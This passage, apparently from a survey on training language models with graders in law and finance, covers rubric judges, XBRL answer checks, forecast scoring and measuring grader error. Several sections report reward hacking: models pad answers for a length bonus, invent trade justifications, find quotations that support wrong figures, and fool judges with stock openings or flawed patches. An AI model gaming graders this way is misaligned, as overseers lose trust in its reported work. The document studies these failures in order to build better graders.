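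Judges also differ, so a close case might have gone the other way before another judge. If the reward depends only on naming the winner, it favors a lucky guess over an honest statement that the case was even. It is better to ask the model for a probability and use a scoring rule that gives honest estimates the highest score on average.

A model may also have memorized the outcome. The models that identified holdings from a citation alone would probably identify the outcomes of many famous cases too. Removing the names may not prevent this if the facts are distinctive. Using only rulings issued after the model's training data ends avoids the problem, but leaves fewer cases.

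Even a perfect record of outcomes couldn't grade legal argument. An excellent brief can lose because the client's facts are bad, and a model can predict results from the judge's history without being able to write a persuasive argument. GRPO also requires a separate score for each of the eight briefs it samples, but the record contains only one ruling, on arguments that someone else made. A judge model could rule on each brief in place of the court, but the reward would then be that model's assessment of the brief.

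### Training runs on legal tasks

Published training runs in law have mostly used answer keys, judge models and rubrics. *LegalΔ* (2025) supplemented ordinary RLVR with a reward for the information that a model's written reasoning contributes, and reports better reasoning and more confident answers than its baselines. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) used a judge model to reward "legal validity", which includes logical consistency, agreement with the expected outcome and the accuracy of cited provisions. The judge relies on its own legal knowledge to check the citations, although a program could check article numbers against the official text.

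*RAR²* (2026) offers more detailed results. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on half of PRBench's tasks and tested them on the other half. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every criterion five times for each answer. The method ignores a criterion when the differences between answers are too small compared with the judge's inconsistency on the same answer. The table gives the larger model's scores, in percent:

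| Tasks | Ordinary rubric reward | Unreliable criteria removed |
|---|---|---|
| Law, hard | 38.4 | 42.2 |
| Law, other | 46.6 | 50.9 |
| Finance, hard | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| Finance, other | 48.2 | 53.4 |

The judge made many mistakes during training. Experts agreed with 72% of its ordinary verdicts on a sample of PRBench answers. It credited 22% of the criteria the experts marked as failed and rejected 37% of those they marked as passed. This gives a kappa of about 0.41, well below the 0.60 for PRBench's own judge, though that judge was tested on different answers and against different experts.

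The same judge also scored the final test, so the gains could partly reflect its biases. To check this, experts compared answers from the two versions of the smaller model without knowing which was which. In 100 pairs of answers to law and finance questions, they preferred the version trained without the unreliable criteria 79 times and the other version 18 times. This is good evidence that overall quality improved, but an expert who didn't look up the cited case could still prefer a fluent answer with a misleading citation.

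## Finance: figures, analyst judgment and market returns

Financial work looks easier to grade than legal work because so much of it ends in a number. Written advice still needs rubrics, such as those in the finance half of PRBench, but rewards in finance can also be based on three other sources: the figures in company filings, the labels that experienced investors give to documents, and the returns on an investment strategy. Of these three, filings are the best grader and returns are the worst, because returns are very noisy even though they come closest to what investors want.

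### Reading a figure from a filing

American public companies tag the figures in their annual reports (10-Ks) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) in a machine-readable format called XBRL. The tags record the figures' value, unit, scale and period, so a designer can build thousands of answer keys without paying annotators.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) used these tags to write 1,000 questions about 90 filings. Ten small open-weight models had to give a figure, its page and a word-for-word quotation containing it. A program checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the figure. The best model gave the right figure with valid evidence for 82.7% of the answerable questions.

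The program didn't use the answer key, so the experiment also shows how much a grader can catch without one. Across the ten models, 944 wrong figures passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong, and in 30% the figure came from another period or column of the right line. For a question about how much a Bank of America derivatives item had changed in the first nine months of 2025, one model quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but answered −2,874. The correct figure was 3,145, in the next column.

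When an answer failed, Nandula told the model which check it had failed and let it try again. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. Some models kept their wrong figure and found a line that contained it. A model trained against this program could learn to do the same, so a reward should compare the figure with the answer key as well as check the evidence.

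### Which year, and which version of the accounts

Even a correct answer key can mislead if the question doesn't specify the period precisely. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested models on 500 questions about single figures in a database run by the researchers' employer, Daloopa. The best setup answered 90.8% correctly, and confusion about periods caused 29 of its 46 errors. One question concerned the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. The model requested 2023, but Daloopa labels fiscal years by the calendar year in which they start, so it should have requested 2022.

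A model trained on this database could learn Daloopa's convention and then make mistakes with another vendor's data. Including the start and end dates in the question is safer. If the company later restated its results, the question must also specify the filing, because the original and restated figures are both genuine.

Graders can reject correct answers by checking them against the wrong figures. *VeriFin* (2026), which turns financial claims into formal checks, rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 after comparing it with figures for 2026. It rejected another after mistaking the value of a company's property net of depreciation for the gross value.

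Programs are still much better than judge models at checking reported figures, but not at checking longer calculations. *FinVerify* (2026) checks answers against XBRL data and accounting identities. On questions about filed figures, it rejected 94 of 96 wrong numerical answers. It also rejected 17 correct answers, compared with 247 for a judge model. But of 167 correct multi-step answers, *FinVerify* rejected 65 and the judge only 12. Sending the program's rejections to a judge therefore makes sense for multi-step answers, as it does with other answer checkers.

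### How much tolerance to allow

A question from Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) shows why the tolerance matters. It asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care, and the minimum for many plans is 85%. Centene had medical costs of $86,264 million and premium revenue of $100,055 million:

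86,264 / 100,055 = 86.22%

A model that also includes service revenue in the denominator gets

86,264 / 103,800 = 83.11%

The second answer, 83.11%, is 3.6% below the first, 86.22%. A checker with a 5% tolerance, which *SleuthBench* (2026) uses for questions about general data tables, would accept it. But 83.11% is below the 85% minimum and suggests that Centene owed a rebate, while 86.22% suggests that it didn't. A 1% tolerance would accept answers from 85.36% to 87.08%, which excludes the wrong ratio but includes the 86.2% that Centene reported. The tolerance should be smaller than any error that would change the decision.

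Small percentages need an absolute tolerance instead of a relative one. If profit rises from $349 million to $351 million, it grows by 0.573%. A model that correctly rounds this to 0.6% is off by almost 5% in relative terms, so its answer would fail a 1% tolerance but pass an absolute tolerance of 0.05 percentage points. Rounding too early causes larger errors. To one decimal place, the same profits are $0.3 billion and $0.4 billion, and growth calculated from those figures is 33%, which a grader should reject under any sensible tolerance.

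The Centene question also shows how hard it is to write a question with only one defensible answer. The law applies the minimum to individual plans, not to the whole company. According to the published model answer, which passed every check, Centene owed no rebate on a consolidated basis but carried a $238 million liability for such rebates at the end of 2020. An analyst who answered "yes, on some plans" would therefore have a good case.

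### The right number from the wrong method

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on building complete financial spreadsheets, such as a model for valuing an acquisition. One agent had to add up the previous four quarters at each date but used the wrong range of quarters. It still got the expected answer because the quarterly values were so similar. In another task, an agent calculated a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows outside the spreadsheet and pasted in the results. The numbers were right, but they would not have updated if a manager had changed an assumption.

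Checking only the final values against an answer key would miss both faults. The benchmark's judge model caught both, and its verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert annotations. Five people with MBAs or finance jobs spent more than 700 hours developing and checking the rubric.

A program could catch many of these faults at lower cost, much as a test suite does for code. It would change an input such as the growth rate, recalculate the workbook, and compare the result with that of a reference workbook given the same change. Pasted values would stay the same, and an answer that was right by coincidence would probably become wrong. The designer has to specify the locations of the inputs and outputs so the program can find them.

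The grading method also affects models' scores. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) covers spreadsheets that would take an expert at least five hours to build. In one mode, agents fill in a template and a program compares every cell with a reference. In the other, they start from an empty workbook and are graded on a rubric that allows partial credit. In October 2026 the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 80.8% on templates and 72.6% from scratch. Most weaker models did better from scratch, where they didn't have to match the reference's layout. Grok 4.5, for example, scored 38.3% on templates and 67.3% from scratch.

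In the scratch rubric, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong value. An early mistake in a chain of calculations can therefore make the final valuation useless while most of the formula checks still pass. A training reward that added up these checks would give that workbook a fairly high score.

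*Finance Agent* has a stricter rule that gives zero to any answer with an essential fact or figure wrong. The questions resemble the work of a junior investment banker, and three judge models grade the answers. At the end of October 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.4%, and no model passed every check on much more than half of the questions. The best score for analyzing earnings reports was 84.8%, but the best for financial modeling, where small errors accumulate, was only 34.5%.

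### Training on financial questions

Published training runs in finance have mostly used simpler rewards than these. *DianJin-R1* (2025) trained with GRPO on multiple-choice questions, with one reward for matching the answer key exactly and another for using the right format. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning, on a 7-billion-parameter model. *RealFin* (2026) reports that this training raised accuracy on a Chinese accounting exam from 7.57% to 73.14%. If most of the questions have four options, guessing would score about 25%, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a form that the checker accepts.

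Extra rewards can create new loopholes. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model called Fin-o1 earned a bonus for correct answers longer than 8,192 tokens. The bonus was meant to encourage thorough reasoning about long documents, but a model that can solve a problem in 3,000 tokens earns more by padding its answer.

### Teaching a model what investors find relevant

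Investors also make many judgments that can't be checked against a filing, such as which of the day's articles are worth reading. Su, Zhu and colleagues at AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater, tried to train a model to make such judgments (*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, 2026). They collaborated with Thinking Machines, a start-up that sells the training service they used.

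The study, published in June 2026, covers six tasks. Three involve judging whether a news article is relevant to an investment professional, a central bank document to the direction of interest rates, or a research document to an investor's question. The others involve separating new analysis from recurring boilerplate. Investors found the tasks trivial but struggled to explain their decisions. For example, they considered an article about threatened tariffs on China relevant to US markets, but not an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland.

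Once an investor has labeled a document, an ordinary answer checker can grade the model's answer. Good labels are hard to get, though. Bridgewater first bought them from vendors whose staff weren't experts, and many were wrong. The researchers then trained a model on those labels and tested it on the same documents. Where the model's answer differed from the label, an expert reviewed the label.

This procedure saves a lot of expert time, but it can only find mistakes that the model didn't learn. If the vendors' staff consistently marked small share offerings as relevant, the model would learn to do the same, and no expert would see those labels. A designer should also have experts check a random sample of the labels that the model agrees with.

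The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and began with standard GRPO. ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the accuracy before and after this first stage:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five general models, simple prompt | 45.6–50.1% |
| Five general models, prompt written by experts | 74.3–78.2% |
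| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full recipe | 84.7% |

Three changes to the recipe produced the rest of the gain. The first was to put only one task in each batch and alternate between tasks, which worked 12.1% better than mixing them within a batch. The second was CISPO, a different training formula that limits how much weight a single token can get in an update. It improved accuracy by 10.1%. The third was to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifted from a "teacher", an earlier copy of itself. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher, but only if it had achieved the best score so far on a validation set. This added 3.1% compared with keeping the original model as the teacher. The three figures add up to far more than the total gain because the researchers measured each one by removing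 a single change from the full recipe.

The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general model, GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. It exceeded the 80% accuracy that Bridgewater's investors wanted before relying on such a tool. The five general models in the comparison date from February to May 2026. Later ones may do better, although accuracy hardly changed across these five.

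The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that both companies have a stake in the result and ran the evaluation themselves. The evaluation also compared a model trained on Bridgewater's labels with models given only instructions. The result is good evidence that the labels contain something the investors couldn't put into a prompt, but it doesn't show that the trained model understands finance better. Some of the labels reflect one firm's interests. Bridgewater invests based on broad economic trends, so its experts consider a small share offering uninteresting, while a fund that buys small companies might want to read about it first.

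The study does not report how often its investors agreed with each other. Disagreement between experts limits how well any model can score, as it does on HealthBench, so 84.7% could be close to the highest achievable score or far below it. Anyone building a similar grader should have two experts label a few hundred of the same documents before training.

### Why returns are a noisy reward

An expert's label records what an investor thought of a document, not whether reading it made any money. Market returns seem more objective, and they can be calculated from past prices in seconds without a rubric, but they can easily penalize a good decision or reward a bad one.

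The usual measure of an investment strategy is the Sharpe ratio:

S = (average annual return − return on cash) / standard deviation of annual returns

A strategy that beats cash by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. To tell whether such a result could be luck, analysts use a t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the average is from zero. If returns in different years are independent, it is roughly

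t = S × √(number of years)

A t-statistic of 2 is a common minimum for taking a result seriously. A strategy with a true annual ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns to reach that on average, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. Even then, bad luck will leave the measured t-statistic below 2 about half the time.

Trying many strategies makes the problem worse. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 1,000 such independent strategies will have a ratio of about 3.2 on average. Over 16 years, the best would still have a ratio of about 0.8, which looks better than the skilled strategy's 0.5. A training run that tries millions of decisions and reinforces those that made money is an extreme version of this search.

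GRPO has to compare attempts over much shorter periods. Suppose two strategies have equal volatility and unrelated returns, but one has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the other a ratio of zero. The better strategy earns more on 51% of days, in 54% of months and in 64% of years. If the reward is the next day's return, the worse strategy gets the higher advantage almost half the time.

Averaging over many days and many stocks removes some of this noise, but less than it would if the trades were independent. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so 500 purchases on one day are closer to a few independent bets than to 500, and in a rising market nearly any reason for buying earns a reward. Sampling more attempts doesn't reduce the noise, because each past day has only one market outcome to grade them against.

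Researchers have still trained models to trade, as in *Trading-R1* (2025). *Trade-R1* (2026), a separate project, found that this kind of training led to reward hacking. The models became "momentum machines" that memorized patterns and invented justifications for their trades. The paper adds a reward for reasoning that fits both the retrieved evidence and the final decision. This discourages invented justifications, but it depends on a grader for the reasoning, and a well-supported trade can still lose money. *Learning to Trade Like an Expert* (Pan and Liew, 2026) trains models on multiple-choice questions from textbooks and market history, partly because markets don't supply a right answer.

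### When the model already knows what happened

Backtesting, which means testing a strategy on past prices, gives misleading results if the strategy uses information that wasn't available at the time. This is called look-ahead bias. Ordinary trading programs can avoid it by using only data from before each trade, but a language model's training data may include the outcome. For example, a model deciding whether to buy Silicon Valley Bank shares in a backtest set in February 2023 may draw on training data about the bank's failure that March.

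*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a way to measure this. It estimates how likely the model is to know each outcome already, then fits an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × known + d × (forecast × known)

A positive d means that the forecasts are more accurate when the model probably knows the outcome, which is evidence of look-ahead bias. A d of zero doesn't rule out that bias. The paper tested Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ends in December 2023. In 2024, the estimated chance that the model knew the outcome fell sharply and d was statistically indistinguishable from zero, as one would expect if memory had been helping the earlier forecasts.

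*DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve small models, each on text ending in a different year from 2013 to 2024. In a forecasting test, the setup with look-ahead clearly outperformed the one without it (t = 10.65).

Using only outcomes from after the model's training ends, as suggested for court rulings, works less well in finance. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that long backtests mislead, while the period after training is too short for reliable conclusions. With six months of post-training data, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of only 0.35. The paper tries to make older data usable by using a prompt to draw out what the model has memorized, then subtracting the influence of those memories from its predictions. The method doesn't require retraining, but it can only correct for memories that the prompt brings out.

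Look-ahead bias does more harm in training than in a backtest. Attempts that draw on memorized market outcomes earn the highest returns, so GRPO reinforces recall, which doesn't help with future trades. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) warns that backtested returns often collapse once trading moves beyond the period covered by the model's training data.

### Scoring forecasts instead of profits

It is easier to grade a model on its forecasts than on its profits. The model could estimate the probability that a company's revenue will exceed a given figure, and the next filing will show whether it did. As with predictions of court rulings, the reward should favor honest probabilities. Scoring rules that do this are called proper, and the Brier score is a common choice:

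penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is luck, and the forecaster can't change it. The first part is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

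A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast, but a model can answer far more questions than a strategy can have independent years. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one model always predicts 70% while another always predicts 50%. About 84 independent questions would distinguish them with a t-statistic of 2. Distinguishing 70% from 65% takes more than 1,300. The questions have to cover different companies, periods and subjects, because 84 forecasts about banks in the same quarter may all depend on one change in interest rates. The questions also have to resolve after the model's training data ends. The forecasting company Mantic describes training models to answer such questions in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

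The usual GRPO formula can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half of a group's forecasts say 70% and half say 90%. The 70% forecasts have the lower average penalty, 0.21 against 0.25. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every forecast an advantage of +1 or −1. The 90% forecasts get +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, so their average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes the model overconfident. Without the division, their average advantage is −0.02, and training favors the 70% forecasts.

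### What returns leave out

Even a long and honest record of returns omits much of what a financial professional has to consider, including the risk of rare losses. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes might gain about 1% a month for five years, with monthly returns that vary by only half a percentage point. Its Sharpe ratio would be nearly 7. If it then loses 60% in a crash, an investor who started with $100 has about $73 left. A program can enforce limits on borrowing, position size and losses in simulated crashes, and give a reward of zero to any strategy that breaks them, but someone still has to decide which crashes to simulate.

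An investment also has to suit the client. A portfolio of shares may be a good choice for a 30-year-old and a bad one for a retired couple who need the money next year, even though both would earn the same return. A grader can check a recommendation against a stated time horizon or a ban on certain assets, but those checks can't establish whether the client understood the risk or whether the adviser should have asked about an expected medical bill.

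Returns don't measure disclosure either. An adviser who hides a fee or a conflict of interest may earn the client as much as one who reveals it. A client would need the kind of information in the notice at the end of Bridgewater's study, which warns that simulated results don't reflect actual trading or management costs, that Bridgewater may have a financial interest in the investments discussed, and that the material doesn't take any reader's needs into account. A grader with a rubric can check whether a model's advice includes such warnings, but a compliance officer has to confirm that they are true and that the client will notice them.

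## Measuring a grader's errors before training

Market returns are an extreme case, but every grader makes mistakes. Published error rates describe other models' outputs on other tasks, so anyone about to train against a grader should measure its errors on their own task. A few hundred expert labels can expose a bad grader before anyone wastes a training run on it. A grader that passes this check may still become less accurate during training, because the outputs change as the model learns.

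### Collecting the labels

1. Sample outputs from the model before its training starts, with the same prompts and settings that training will use.
2. Have experts label the outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Count false positives and false negatives separately.
4. Add outputs with deliberate flaws, and count the errors on those separately too.
5. Grade the same outputs several times to see whether the verdicts change.

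The sample should cover many prompts, with only one or two outputs for each. A grader that fails on one answer to a question often fails on the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of answer checkers in which failures within a group of eight outputs had a correlation of 0.53, although part of this may come from the difficulty of the prompts. The number of independent observations in n equally correlated ones is roughly

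n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation. By this formula, eight outputs for one prompt are worth about 1.7 outputs for different prompts.

Experts should label whether each output meets each rubric criterion, which tests the grader, and whether they would accept the work, which tests the rubric. Two experts should label each output independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

It is hard to keep experts from knowing which model they are grading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, removed the models' names from the files that experts compared. The experts may still have recognized some models, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison also took an expert more than an hour on average, so 200 of them would take at least five weeks of full-time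 work.

### J and the learning signal

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Youden's index, J, combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything or flips a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, the grader accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

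Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, so J is 0.85. A correct output then scores 0.95 on average and an incorrect one 0.10, a gap equal to J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the grader's scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) therefore gives the average difference in advantage between correct and incorrect outputs as J/σ.

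Here is what this grader does with 2,000 outputs on an easier task and on a hard one:

| | 30% of outputs are right | 5% of outputs are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 570 of 600 | 95 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 140 of 1,400 | 190 of 1,900 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are right | 80% | 33% |
| Advantage gap, J/σ | 1.78 | 2.43 |
| Advantage gap with a perfect grader | 2.18 | 4.59 |

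The same grader misleads most on hard tasks, where the model has most to learn. On the hard task, two-thirds of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Its error rates haven't changed, but there are far more wrong outputs for it to accept by mistake. The advantage gap is about half of what a perfect grader would give, compared with about four-fifths on the easier task.

Training on the hard task can still work if the mistakes are random, because right outputs get a higher advantage on average. But the formula assumes that every wrong output is equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that a tenth of the wrong outputs contain a certain phrase, and that the grader accepts all of those and rejects the other wrong outputs. The false-positive rate is still 10% and J is still 0.85, but on the hard task a wrong output with the phrase gets an average advantage of +2.45, compared with +2.31 for a right output.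 J doesn't measure whether the false positives have something in common, so somebody has to read them to find out.

Error rates can also vary with difficulty, which a single average over all the prompts would hide. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader with no reference answer rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. If the example grader had a false-negative rate of 49% on the hard task, its J there would be 0.41, and only 21% of the outputs it accepted would be right.

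Sample size matters most for whichever kind of output, right or wrong, is rare. With 200 wrong outputs, a false-positive rate of 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points. But 400 outputs from the hard task contain only about 20 right ones, so rejecting one more of those raises the false-negative rate by about five points. Designers can add right answers from experts or a stronger model, though the grader's error rate on those may differ from its rate on the trained model's own.

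Labeling equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs can save money, but each group then has to be weighted by its true size, here 285 accepted outputs and 1,715 rejected ones. On the hard task, about 67 of 100 accepted outputs would be wrong, as would nearly all of 100 rejected ones. Pooling these labels without weighting gives a false-positive rate of 40% instead of 10%.

There is no general rule for how high J must be. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also report that false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

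### Agreement and the human ceiling

Many papers report only how often a grader agrees with experts, which can make a poor grader look good. As on HealthBench, a grader that marks everything as met can agree with experts most of the time, but its J is 0. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reports 96.2% agreement between its automatic grader and human raters on pass/fail criteria. Both passed about 70% of the criteria, so they would have agreed 57.6% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91. If both had passed 95%, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same 96.2% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.60.

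Experts disagree much more on some tasks than on others, and their disagreement limits how well any grader can score. In *MKA* the human raters agreed 99.8% of the time, so its grader has some room to improve. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), on German tax law, three evaluators with a background in tax law marked 20 statements, and all three gave the same mark on only three of the statements. The automatic grader's scores tracked the average human mark fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When experts differ this much, several of them should label each output, because one expert's marks are a poor standard.

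OpenAI's comparison falls between these. Experts in *GDPval* saw a model's work next to a human professional's and chose the better one or called a tie. OpenAI then built an automatic grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choice. It scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

where H is the expert's score and A is the grader's. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

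A grader that tossed a coin would score 50% on this measure, so the five-point difference means the automatic grader beat chance by only about three-quarters as much as another expert did. It also agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own responses. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when they needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

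An agreement rate also weights every mistake equally. OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better after all, and in roughly 3% they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Disagreeing with the first expert would lower a grader's agreement rate by the same amount in either case. Before training, someone should read any outputs the grader accepted that could hurt a patient or client, however few there are.

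Some disagreement between a grader and humans does no harm in training. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that an automatic score was within ten points of a human's in 40% of comparisons, while two humans' scores were that close in 46.7%. The automatic scores were 6.4 points more lenient on average. If the grader added exactly 6.4 points to every output in a GRPO group, subtracting the group's mean would remove the effect. Leniency is a problem when it varies between outputs in the same group, so the human-labeled set should include several outputs for at least some of the prompts to measure that variation.

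### Which graders accept too much

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The general type is a rough guide:

| Grader | Usual error | Evidence from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Rejects right answers | Precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, with much lower recall |
| Tests written by people | Accept wrong code | Expanding one benchmark's tests 80-fold lowered pass rates by up to 28.9% |
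| Repair tests written by a model | Reject right code | 61.9% were defective and failed the reference fix |
| Scripts that check an agent's work | Accept shortcuts | Exploit rates of 0–22.3% across 13 leading models |
| Judge model with a reference | Accepts wrong answers | Answers on which judges disagreed were mostly wrong |
| One reward model for mathematics | Rejects right answers | Accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones |
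| Judge model with a rubric | Credits unmet criteria | A weak judge had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives in science |

Newer evidence shows why a designer shouldn't rely on the type alone. *RAR²* compared four rubric judges with experts on PRBench, the set of law and finance tasks. The error rates below follow from its published counts:

| Judge | Agreement | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
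|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 72% | 22% | 37% | 0.41 |
| Hy4 preview | 75% | 19% | 34% | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 14% | 26% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 14% | 23% | 0.63 |

All four judges had a higher false-negative rate than false-positive rate, the opposite of the weak judge in the survey. Even the best had a J of only 0.63, despite 83% agreement.

### Flawed answers and fluent ones

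An ordinary sample may contain no example of the grading mistake that a model later learns to exploit, so it helps to test the grader on deliberately flawed outputs too. Some should contain professional errors, like the altered doses that most medical rubrics missed, and others should contain nothing of value. Gupta and Joshi cite averages for how often judge models accepted single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:". The rates were 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1.

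One attempt to fool a grader isn't enough to measure its errors. In a study of coding tasks covered by the same survey, an attacker got a known-wrong patch past the tests in 18.4% of tasks on the first attempt and in 28.5% when it could keep trying. A model in training gets many more attempts than the attacker did.

The opposite test is to include good professional work and see whether the grader recognizes it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta report, did this with published computer science papers. The researchers removed one section from each paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges rated the model's version better in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position can't explain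 the result.

Rubrics made the bias worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for generating each section's rubric, the model's version of the section scored higher every time. The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so sections that restated the whole paper gained points and authors lost points for leaving things out. Long medical checklists had a similar effect in the ProRubric experiment.

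Li and colleagues then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections scored higher. On five papers held back from this process, the model's sections had outscored the human ones by an average of 4.2 points. With the revised instructions, the human sections scored 2.8 points higher on average. Training Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics seemed to improve its writing. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model over the original by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories.

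Meta first published these results on a blog in September 2026. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgments. The researchers made those judgments themselves and compared two models with each other, so they didn't test whether the human sections were better. The researchers assumed they were because they had chosen high-quality papers. A designer who repeats the test with old contracts or discharge letters should also have experts compare the versions, since some of the originals will be worse.

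### Nine judges, two votes

Adding more judges reduces mistakes only if the judges make different ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer.

If the nine judges had made their mistakes independently, fewer than one item in 1,000 should have fooled all of them. In fact all nine were wrong on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the formula for correlated observations gives

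9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

People often disagree about these sentences, and the models are no longer the newest, so the exact figure may not apply to a panel grading legal memos. Once experts have labeled a sample, a designer can easily check by recording where each judge is wrong and calculating how correlated those errors are before paying for a panel.

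Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding which outputs an expert should read. Experts should also read some of the unanimous verdicts, because when Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

### Grading the same output again

A judge model can also give the same answer different scores. *RAR²* had three judges each grade the same 100 PRBench answers four times. The total score was identical all four times for 76 answers with GPT-6 Astra, 62 with Claude Opus 5 and 40 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. If the scores of two outputs in a GRPO group differ by less than the judge's scores vary on repeated grading, their advantages are partly random.

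The simplest remedy for unstable verdicts is greedy decoding, which makes the judge always choose its most likely next word. This made verdicts more stable, but a stable judge can still repeat the same mistake, and agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with the judge's highest reasoning setting.

*RAR²* instead uses the five verdicts that its judge gives on each criterion in training to decide which criteria to trust. Suppose that four of the 16 outputs in a group get these numbers of "met" verdicts out of five:

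| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Criterion B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With one verdict per output, both criteria could appear to separate two good outputs from two bad ones. Repeated verdicts show that criterion A does separate them, at least according to the judge, while the verdicts on criterion B are close to random.

The method fits a Beta-Binomial model to these counts. It assumes that each output has its own probability of a "met" verdict, and that the five verdicts are like five tosses of a coin with that probability. The probabilities vary between outputs according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The fit estimates φ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same output. The reliability of an average of K verdicts is then

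ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from stable differences between outputs. With five verdicts, a φ of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.83, and a φ of 0.1 gives 0.36. The method drops a criterion for the whole group if it estimates less than a 55% probability that ρ is at least 0.5. It makes an exception for criteria worth 8 points or more, positive or negative, and for those with too little evidence to judge.

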